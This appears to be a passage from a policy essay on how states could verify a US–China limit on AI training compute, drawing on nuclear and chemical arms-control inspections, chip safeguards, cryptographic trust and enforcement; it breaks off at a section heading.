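Better monitoring can also make spying easier, because software that finds a hidden training run in a set of records can find other information there too. Regular reports of total chip use might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, hiring data and published research. It could also store them and analyse them again with the AI systems available five years later.

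Last, Daley warns that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. Opponents of a full test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but digging such a cavity unnoticed would have been hard, and each side assumed whatever difficulty suited its case. Opponents of a compute limit could make similar arguments about every imaginable way to evade it.

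These problems can make each other worse. A state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Politicians in the rival state then demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better analysis might not break this cycle. In the invented example, suppose new software raised the chance of detecting cheating from records alone to 70 per cent. Cheating would then be worth only 9 points, low enough for a deal. But the deal would still fail if the software also let the monitoring state extract 11 points' worth of secrets from the same records.

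Daley argues from history and measures none of these effects for AI, so the essay identifies the danger better than it estimates its size. Its main remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage of other information in six limited verification tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture that this would work for a whole system against a hostile state.

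The essay also calls for joint testing before governments fix their positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 test-ban treaty later adopted. AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing, and Daley suggests starting with national or unofficial exercises.

### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

An engineer with unrestricted access to an AI data centre could learn four kinds of secret. The most obvious is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Training methods may be worth even more to a rival, because they would also improve its next model. Customers' documents and conversations belong to outsiders who never agreed to an inspection. The timing and amount of any work the armed forces do at the site could also be revealing, even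 if inspectors never saw its content.

These secrets differ enormously in size, which affects how well a verifier can protect them. A hidden leak of 5,000 bits a second would take about 50 years to transmit the terabyte of weights in a model with 500 billion parameters. It would take less than seven seconds to transmit a four-kilobyte note on the best training settings, and a twentieth of a second to transmit a 256-bit encryption key. Limiting how fast data can leave a building therefore protects weights far better than it protects methods or keys.

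Network taps would avoid most of this exposure by sending the verifier short codes called hashes instead of the data itself. But if a developer hashed a single training setting with 1,000 plausible values, the verifier could hash all 1,000 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer has to mix a long random number into the data before hashing it.

The flow of hashes also shows when data moved and roughly how much. If a developer saved a one-terabyte checkpoint at two bytes per parameter, the verifier could infer that the model had about 500 billion parameters. Padding the files to a standard size would hide this but would require extra storage and traffic.

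A yes-or-no answer reveals even less. An honest developer gives away only one bit of information by answering "Did this run stay below 10^26 FLOP?" But a verifier who could choose a new threshold each time could halve the range of possible totals with every question, and after ten questions would know the total to within a thousandth of the original range. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier can ask them.

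Narrow answers have a drawback for the verifier too. Inspectors walking through a building may notice an extra cable or a locked room that nobody mentioned. If they receive only a "yes" from a sealed device, their confidence depends entirely on that device.

### How rivals have vetted each other's equipment

Nuclear specialists distinguish between *authentication*, which is how inspectors satisfy themselves that a monitoring device gives true readings, and *certification*, which is how the host satisfies itself that the device is safe and leaks no secrets. The two conflict because whichever side was last alone with the device could have altered it.

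The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In August, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to measure an American test, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. Scientists calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

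A cable so close to a bomb might also pick up electrical signals that hinted at the bomb's design, so the host had good reason to examine the equipment beforehand. The two sides vetted it together and compared methods on real explosions. In 1990 they agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty finally took effect.

Duplicates are another way to build trust. The inspectors bring ten identical devices, and the host chooses one to use and takes the other nine apart. If the inspectors had rigged one device, the host would have only a one in ten chance of choosing it. If they had rigged all ten, the host would find tampering in all nine it took apart. This works only if taking a device apart would reveal the tampering.

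Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The owners would not let inspectors see its shape or exact composition, so specialists designed an *information barrier*, a shielded enclosure containing detectors and a small computer. The equipment tests whether plutonium is present, is weapons-grade and exceeds an agreed amount. Inspectors see only a red or green light, and the detailed measurements stay inside the enclosure.

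The partners developed the method and a draft legal framework but never used them to inspect weapons material. The initiative is therefore good evidence that engineers can design such a device, but much weaker evidence that governments would rely on one. Good equipment may not be enough. Britain and the United States rehearsed the monitored dismantling of a warhead in 2010 and 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily participants' confidence could break down, even between allies.

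Some engineers propose repeating samples of AI training in sealed rooms. These rooms are also information barriers, since the work stays inside and only the result comes out. A plutonium detector needs only simple electronics, while repeating AI training needs powerful chips. An H100 chip has about 80 billion transistors, and taking the chip apart to inspect it destroys it and might not reveal a few malicious changes.

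### Chips that the other side made

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to control a device or take data from it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one.

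The episode is a warning for any agreement that depends on features inside the chip, though it doesn't show that the H20 was unsafe. Chinese officials see spyware in the same location check that reassures American officials. Their suspicion has a reasonable technical basis, because Nvidia holds the keys that approve the chip's firmware, and the American government might force the company to use them. American officials would have the same worry about a safeguard built into a Huawei chip.

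Cankaya's off-chip design tries to avoid the problem. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong article, calls it the "Glass Perimeter" and says it assumes rivals will probably never agree on a chip they both trust. But they can agree to physical inspection, and each can trust chips from its own country. The two sides' electronics therefore never touch, and signals pass between them only through the glass splitters on the cables, pulsed LEDs and light sensors.

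The same principle applies to the computers that repeat the training. All the sets of computers must agree, so a government that tampers with its own cannot produce a false "yes", but it can cause a disagreement. A government wanting to delay an awkward finding could make its own computers fail and blame the other side's. The agreement would need a deadline for resolving such disputes, and a rule for what each side may conclude if the deadline passes.

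### When signatures can no longer be trusted

Much of the evidence from technical safeguards, including a chip's reports on its firmware and its replies to location checks, depends on digital signatures. This evidence is sound only if nobody can forge a signature without the chip's secret key.

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect digital signatures, let alone the ones AI chips use. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum cryptography standards, which are meant to resist attack by quantum computers.

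A recent attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, shows what a serious break would look like. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack, found with AI, significantly weakens HAWK. No system in commercial use was affected. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack can recover secret keys from a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours, which lets the attacker sign any message. A state that could recover the keys in AI chips could use one computer to sign messages as thousands of chips while it moved the real ones to a hidden site.

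A government might also know about a weakness that its rival does not. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their findings to the American government and consulted it about what to publish. Chinese negotiators would have reason to wonder whether the United States could already forge signatures under a scheme it was asking them to accept.

Two signatures would reduce that risk. Each side could choose its own algorithm, and the verifier would accept a report only if both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to break both. Chips already in use are harder to fix because the manufacturer fused their original keys into the silicon. Network taps depend less on signatures. If the verifier's own equipment stores each hash as it arrives, a forged signature cannot change the record later, although the hash function must still be secure.

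## Political bargains, companies and enforcement

An inspectorate can work only where governments have agreed to let it in, and when it finds a violation, someone else has to act on it. Both access and enforcement depend on what each state gains from the agreement.

### What states got in return for inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states, because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, all members promise in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament, and those without nuclear weapons have a right to civilian nuclear technology under Article IV. They also gain some assurance about their neighbours, who accept the same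 inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspection. In December 1967, while the treaty was still being negotiated, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. He wanted to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The other four states later made their own offers. The IAEA uses these offers sparingly, since a country that can legally build bombs has little reason to divert plutonium from a power station.

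About 180 of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2025 have comprehensive agreements and no nuclear weapons, so the agency's routine work is mostly in countries that gave up those weapons. A limit on AI training would have to bind the countries that lead in AI. American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement that made inspection voluntary for the leading countries would leave most large training runs unchecked. The missile treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other are better precedents for binding the strongest powers.

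It is also unclear what the United States could offer China in return for inspection. The closest equivalent of Article IV would be access to advanced chips, but American policy is moving towards restricting that access. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and end Chinese remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

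*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls out of the talks. That may make the talks easier to start, but it would also remove the most valuable thing the United States could trade for inspections. Trading chips would also be risky, because China would keep them if the agreement collapsed. Similarly, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

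### Why a leading state might refuse

A state that expects to win a race has less reason to call it off. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Whether a leader should refuse depends on how secure its lead is and how dangerous the race is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the lead is worth 10 points, losing it costs 10, and a reliable agreement is worth zero. If q is the leader's chance of staying ahead and R is what the race costs it in accidents and other dangers, then

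value of racing = 10q − 10(1 − q) − R

A leader that is 90 per cent sure of staying ahead does better by racing unless R is more than 8 points. If it is only 60 per cent sure, it does better with an agreement once R exceeds 2 points.

A lead in AI may not be secure. Amodei's own list of measures against China includes protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets, and stricter action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He would have little reason to propose these if rivals could not copy much of the leader's work.

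The dangers may also be large, though nobody can reliably quantify them. Britain's AI Security Institute told the British government in November that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Brundage argues that countries share an interest in preventing rogue AI and AI-made biological weapons. If inspectors confirmed that everyone met a minimum standard, no developer would have to abandon caution to keep up with competitors.

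The United States has more chips than China, but under a limit on each training run it could no longer use them to train a larger model than China could. It could still use them to serve more customers and run more copies of each model. Negotiators from each country might therefore think that the limit favoured the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given a different reason for refusing, saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026). Verification could address his objection by producing evidence of whether China had stopped, but it cannot resolve the objections of a government that believes it will win and prefers to keep going.

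In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a way to slow AI development without first reaching a deal. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks stricter export controls would preserve the American lead and give companies room to work more carefully. This plan would need no inspectors in China, but it would work only while the lead lasts, and it gives China a reason to catch up quickly instead of accepting limits.

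### Private companies and their secrets

Companies own most of the data centres that treaty inspectors would enter, and they have secrets to protect even from people they have invited in. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have done useful things but have not given the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Inspectors working for a treaty body that included China would probably meet much more resistance.

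Private ownership has not prevented inspection elsewhere. Companies own many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and some of these companies guard valuable designs. In the early 1980s the countries that owned centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA and Euratom on how to inspect enrichment plants. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes. They do not need to study how a centrifuge works to look for signs that the operator has rearranged the pipes to make highly enriched uranium.

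The chemical industry is an even better counter-example, because its plants are mostly private and some of their equipment can make either pesticides or nerve agents. The main American trade association still supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped negotiators design inspections that companies could accept. American officials practised inspections at a private plant in West Virginia in 1989, four years before the convention opened for signature.

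The association had a commercial motive. Members of the convention restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and the association warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. An AI agreement could include a similar rule, with members selling advanced chips only to other members. This would give most countries a strong incentive to join, but the incentive would be weak for China, which makes some of its own chips.

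The convention's rules also limit what inspectors learn. Its three lists, called schedules, group chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Plants that make chemicals from the third schedule, which have large commercial uses, are open to inspection only if they produce more than 200 tonnes a year, and routine visits there last at most 24 hours. Inspectors from the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, can run their sample-analysis software in a "blinded" mode that reports only the chemicals relevant to the convention. This conceals a company's other ingredients, much as an information barrier conceals the design of a warhead.

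The chemical case is less reassuring in two ways. Chemical companies gave up almost no business, because they were not selling nerve agents, whereas a limit on AI training would restrict the product that leading AI companies compete to improve. American law also weakened the inspections. Under a 1998 act, the president can refuse an inspection on national security grounds, no sample may leave the country for analysis, and the government needs a warrant if a site's owner doesn't consent. Congress would probably face demands for similar exceptions in an AI law, and China could adopt the same exceptions.

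Some AI companies may want inspection anyway, because a company that would prefer to slow down but is afraid of its competitors benefits from proof that they are slowing down too. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made much the same argument about competition, but signing a letter is easier than admitting inspectors from a rival country.

### A technology with many ordinary uses

AI also has far more everyday uses than nuclear technology, which makes both limits and inspections more burdensome. Amodei says he entered the field because he hoped AI would speed up biomedical research. A treaty that slowed such work, or exposed every business that used AI to inspectors, would lose support quickly.

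The nuclear and chemical treaties dealt with ordinary use by ignoring small amounts. An AI agreement could do the same, and the number of owners it affected would depend mostly on where governments set the limit. H100s cost roughly $31,000 each in 2025. At 40 per cent of peak speed, an owner who wanted to finish a banned run within a year would need about this many:

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Cost of the chips |
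|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | $2.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | $250 million |

Inspectors enforcing the higher limit could leave almost every hospital, university and ordinary business alone, but under the lower limit they would have to deal with many organisations that have never trained a leading model. Better algorithms push governments towards the lower limit, so the burden on ordinary users would probably grow.

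Everyday use of chips and data centres also makes punishment harder. If other countries responded to a secret training run by cutting off a state's chip supply or its access to foreign data centres, they would also hurt its hospitals and businesses, and the companies that sell to them. Governments might therefore hesitate even when the evidence was clear.

### From detection to enforcement

Governments decide how to respond to what inspectors find. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), an article in the legal magazine Lawfare, examines three cases in which that decision was harder than the inspection.

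The first is Iran, where the inspectors' findings led the UN Security Council to impose sanctions. The sanctions brought about the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. The Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much in return for too little and that its inspections were inadequate.

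OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons, and in 2021 the organisation's members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights. Stronger penalties needed Security Council approval, and Russia, which supported Syria, could veto them.

In the third case, the American government concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and imposed sanctions. Wasil notes that Russia also lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but that the organisation did not officially investigate the allegations.

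Wasil concludes that inspectors provide valuable evidence but cannot replace the support of powerful states, and that no agreement should count on constant compliance. But an AI agreement would not have to last forever. Wasil thinks its purpose would be to give researchers enough time to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Brundage wrote in an essay that the IAEA had access and credibility to a large extent, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". Governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, a detail that inspections could not easily settle. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects it in AI too. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but struggle with the top thousand, or fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety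 feature because it slowed down automated research.

He also worries about breakout time, the time a state needs to build a weapon once it decides to. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away, which left time for diplomacy. In AI, Brundage thinks a dangerous change could conceivably take hours or even minutes, although the most dangerous activities might still need months. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could help inspectors keep up.

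### Would another verifier have changed the outcome?

A different verifier would probably not have kept the United States in the Iran deal. Better inspections would have addressed one of the administration's complaints, but the administration also thought the deal itself was bad. Instruments would not have settled the dispute of June 2025 either, because no sensor can measure a government's intentions. They might have reduced doubts about Iran's material and equipment if Iran had kept them running. But a government that can expel inspectors can usually disconnect their devices too, and Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022.

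In Syria, an established agency, a new one and American intelligence would all have met the same Russian veto. The case against Russia is slightly different because the OPCW generally needs a member's request before it can investigate an alleged attack. An inspectorate that could start its own inquiries might have produced an official finding, though Russia could still have blocked any action by the Security Council.

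The rules for responding to a violation matter more than who finds it. The Iran deal's negotiators knew that a veto could block new sanctions, so they arranged for the old UN sanctions to return 30 days after a party complained of serious violations, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned as designed in 2025, but Iran then voided its latest inspection agreement, so the penalty reduced inspectors' access.

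The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, so neither could expect the Council to punish the other for breaking an AI agreement. Their main sanction would be to stop complying themselves. How well that works depends on how quickly they detect a violation. Suppose each state has 100,000 H100s, enough to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. One starts a banned run, inspectors discover it on day 10, and the other takes five days to decide to start its own. The second state then finishes 15 days behind. If it had only 25,000 chips, it would need 116 days and finish 102 days behind. The threat to resume training therefore protects a state with many chips much better than one with few.

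Technical safeguards could build part of the penalty into the hardware. If chips needed regular licences to keep working, a government could cut them off without first winning a vote in the Security Council. But someone would have to control the licences, and neither of the two leading powers is likely to let its rival switch off its data centres. If both governments had to approve each licence, either could stop the other's chips during an unrelated quarrel. Such chips look more practical for companies and smaller states than for the two leading powers.

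### The right to contest a finding

States that doubt they could challenge an accusation have another reason to refuse inspection. One analysis of 128 arms control agreements scored each for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the duties to report and comply) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together across the agreements, while recourse lagged behind both. Two-party agreements tended to combine more inspection with heavier duties. Those with many members offered more consultation but weaker inspection powers.

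The IAEA's standard agreement supports the claim. A state can take disputes about the agreement to an outside arbitration tribunal, but it cannot use the tribunal to challenge the board's most serious finding, which is that it cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The state may put its case to the board, which makes the decision itself.

The pattern is weaker evidence about fairness than it first appears, because it comes from counting clauses. A small state with a formal right of appeal may still lack the experts to use it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild by such counts, yet it places most of the burden on states without nuclear weapons. An agreement can also be fair without matching stronger inspection with more recourse. A guilty state could use appeals to gain time, and a ruling after a six-month appeal would come too late to stop a one-month training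 run.

A quick technical recheck would be a better answer. An accused state could ask for other machines to repeat the disputed interval of training, or for laboratories chosen by both sides to examine a device. Such checks would help with disputes about measurements, but would not address whether a small state had any say in the rules. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and later built its own weapons. Countries with few chips might also refuse an AI agreement that the United States and China wrote for them.

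### What governments and companies plan now

In September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, with executives of six companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page voluntary document and quotes the president calling the approach "self-policing". The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and supervision by an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. CNA reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to aim for a first board committee review of compliance by 31 January 2027. A foreign government would have little reason to trust an auditor hired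 by the company under review.

Amodei's proposals of 30 November would put checks into American law and require companies to assess the risks of training and using models internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test advanced models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. Amodei would also let the government block training when a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards.

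The waiting period would need a different kind of verification from a FLOP limit. An evaluator inside a company might notice which model its researchers were using, but counting chips would not show this. Zvi supports independent audits of risk assessments but warns that a company could write one assessment for the law and use another to make its real decisions.

Amodei also supports coordination with China on AI safety, as the third step of a plan he published earlier in the autumn. The first two steps are embedded evaluators and joint work by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI. None of the three would give foreign or international inspectors access to American data centres.

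Britain has the most international plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement does not specify who would employ these experts or whether they could enter a site in another country. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, which may answer some of these questions.

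Trump may be hard to persuade. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), although in November he announced "joint guardrails" with China. Associated Press also reports that the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

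China's recent statements are supportive but general. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for closer coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, Global Times reported. China's account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the dialogue the two countries set up in September is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither the dialogue nor the separate channel for AI incidents includes a right to inspect.

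Experts from both countries published more specific proposals in September. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. The proposals concern how armed forces use AI, so counting training compute would do little to verify them. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

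| Plan | Who would check | International inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company teams, and auditors the companies hire | No, private auditing |
| Amodei's proposals | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | No, domestic checks |
| Manchester Compact | Independent experts, not yet specified | Possible, but not yet proposed |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Nobody | No |
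| Sisson's and Jiang's proposals | Nobody specified | No |

Domestic auditing could still help prepare for international verification. It would give companies practice in keeping records and admitting outsiders, and train people who might later work as inspectors. To be useful to another country, though, the audits would need common standards and some way for foreigners to test the results.

Opinions differ on how much to ask of the United States and China. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* contrasts Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries agree to declare compute and pause training by 2029, with the much lower expectations of people who have negotiated with China. Sun, of Tsinghua, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that verification problems and a lack of strategic trust complicate dialogue between the two countries. Another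 Chinese expert, quoted in the aisafetychina newsletter, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety.

In China's foreign ministry, the department that handles nuclear arms control is also responsible for AI. The US government splits that responsibility among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, so it is less clear who would negotiate the terms of an inspection on its behalf.

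## The arguments for each choice, and ways to combine them

The arguments for using an existing inspection agency and for using technical safeguards both have several steps, some much weaker than others.

### The case for an existing agency

1. Rival states will believe findings only if they come from a neutral inspectorate.
2. Founding a new inspectorate takes years.
3. An existing one already has legal authority, staff and methods.
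4. Its authority, staff and methods would also work for computing.

If all four premises hold, the parties should give the job to a body such as the IAEA.

The first premise, about neutrality, fails for an agreement between two states. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own inspectors under the INF Treaty, and two-party treaties nearly always work that way. The premise holds better for an agreement with many members, because most of them could not check the leading powers themselves.

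The second premise is only partly true. The chemical weapons inspectorate had four years to prepare, but American and Soviet missile inspectors needed only seven months and UNSCOM needed about two months, because governments already employed the people required.

The third premise holds for nuclear material but not for data centres, over which the IAEA has no mandate. Delegating the work to the agency saves time only if it already has the authority to do it, and amending its Statute could take longer than founding a new body.

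The fourth premise holds for only some methods. Inspectors can count, seal and sample chips much as they do nuclear material, but someone can start a banned training run without moving the chips or leaving any dust to detect. Even a full hardware inventory, the closest match in Krawec's mapping, would need new legal powers.

The argument therefore doesn't establish that an existing agency should run the inspections. It does support borrowing an existing agency's trainers, premises and procedures.

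### The case for technical safeguards

1. The violation is a computation, and visitors cannot see it.
2. Devices can give evidence of the computation without exposing secrets.
3. Rivals can trust the devices.
4. The devices can be ready in time.

An inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. But inspectors may not need to see the computations if they can read what people write about them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The companies already keep most of these records, so the inspectors would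 need little new technology. They could also question staff and use AI to search the records for signs of a banned training run.

An operator could falsify a log, but would also have to falsify the related messages, code and power records and get the staff to tell the same story. A team of hundreds would struggle to keep that up, but a small team with a government's help might manage it, especially in a building the inspectors didn't know about. AI Frontiers relies mainly on chip makers' production and sales records to rule out hidden projects, but smuggled chips have already disappeared from such records.

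Whole-lab inspection would also expose a company's training methods to its rivals. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal these secrets by bribing staff, hacking networks or tampering with hardware. This is only partly convincing, because stolen information is usually incomplete, whereas inspectors would get organised access to everything, and the country with the better methods would lose more. The case for devices therefore depends more on how much access states are willing to give than on what inspectors could observe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that wider access can often replace missing technology if governments have enough political will.

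It is undecided whether devices can protect secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks checks that keep information confidential are possible today on a limited scale, for computing that is not very sensitive. Extremely sensitive work, however, would first need serious investment in data-centre security. A leading company's training run is probably that sensitive.

The third premise fails for safeguards built into chips, at least between the United States and China, as the dispute over Nvidia's H20 suggests, and is undecided for off-chip devices. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports that nuclear specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft's design avoids that problem, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole against a hostile state.

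The fourth premise fails for an agreement needed in six months, because the devices are still being piloted. It is not yet clear whether it holds for an agreement that starts in five years.

### When a check fails

Even reliable devices will sometimes give a bad result, and someone has to find out why. Suppose a verifier asks for ten minutes of training data and the data doesn't match the hash that the network tap recorded. Changing one bit changes the whole hash, so the mismatch shows that the data is different but not how much or why. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a storage drive, the checking software may have cut the data in the wrong place, or the operator may have replaced the record of a banned run with that of a permitted one.

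Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If a state can pass off violations as malfunctions, the risk of detection won't deter it. But if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will quickly collapse.

A single failed check is weak evidence of cheating. In the table below, one check in 1,000 fails for technical reasons, a cheating state falsifies 1 per cent of its intervals, and each audit has 300 checks. Before the audit, the verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the state is cheating.

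| Result of the audit | How often an honest state gets it | How often a cheating state gets it | Chance of cheating, given this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 26% | 96% | 16% |
| At least three failures | 0.4% | 64% | 90% |

Waiting for three failures before accusing a state makes a false accusation much less likely, but about a third of audits would then miss a state that is cheating. Investigating each failure is better if most investigations are short.

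Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that discloses more at each step and ends by attributing the failure to error or malice. The draft doesn't specify that procedure. One possible version has four steps:

| Step | Who does it | What they can see | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check using a second stored copy | Machines in the sealed room | Nothing new | A random fault |
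| Use different software and check neighbouring intervals | Technicians from both sides | Settings and logs of the checking equipment | An error in the checking software |
| Inspect the site | Inspectors | Taps, cables, drives and records of who entered | A broken device, or tampering |
| Examine the disputed work | A few inspectors whom both sides accept | The data itself, and the engineers responsible | An honest mistake in the declaration |

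The first step, repeating the check, should resolve most false alarms. If random faults affect one check in 1,000, the same check would fail twice by chance only once in a million. An error in the checking software is harder to rule out, because it would make every repeat fail. It helps if a different team wrote the software for each side's computers.

Inspectors need a legal right to enter the site and reliable records to examine, so record collection must begin before the alarm. Cankaya's design assumes constant monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables, everyone who enters, and what they touch. Inspectors also examine random samples of the devices. If necessary, they could remove an optical part while the system is running and take it to a laboratory. Because a rival might bribe or plant an inspector, the prover could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch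 each other.

Examining the disputed work exposes the most information, which gives a verifier a reason to cause false alarms. It could make its own equipment fail, demand an investigation and learn the other side's secrets. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, because each deliberate fault could leak a bit of information. An investigation could leak much more, so a verifier should not be able to open the data on its own authority.

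Neither party could credibly decide the case alone, because the accused state would be inclined to find an error and its rival would be inclined to find a violation. A joint committee might deadlock. A neutral board could vote, as the IAEA's board did on North Korea in 1993. The inspectors had measured the plutonium, but the board had to decide what the measurements and the refusal of access meant. No device can make that decision because, as Daley argues, it is a political judgement.

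The decision also needs a deadline, because a large site could finish a banned run during a slow investigation. One option is to stop the disputed cluster if the second step doesn't explain the failure. Stopping for a week would lengthen a 90-day run by about 8 per cent, which an honest company could tolerate if it happened rarely.

Attribution is also necessary for deterrence. Cankaya uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught is more than the expected gain. Suppose a banned run is worth 10 points and the loss from getting caught is 50. A 95 per cent chance of detection gives an expected loss of 47.5 points. But if investigators can prove only one violation in six, the expected loss drops to about 8 points and cheating becomes worthwhile. Site access for investigators and a body that can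 decide the case would do much more to fix this than better sensors, which would help little.

### Four combinations

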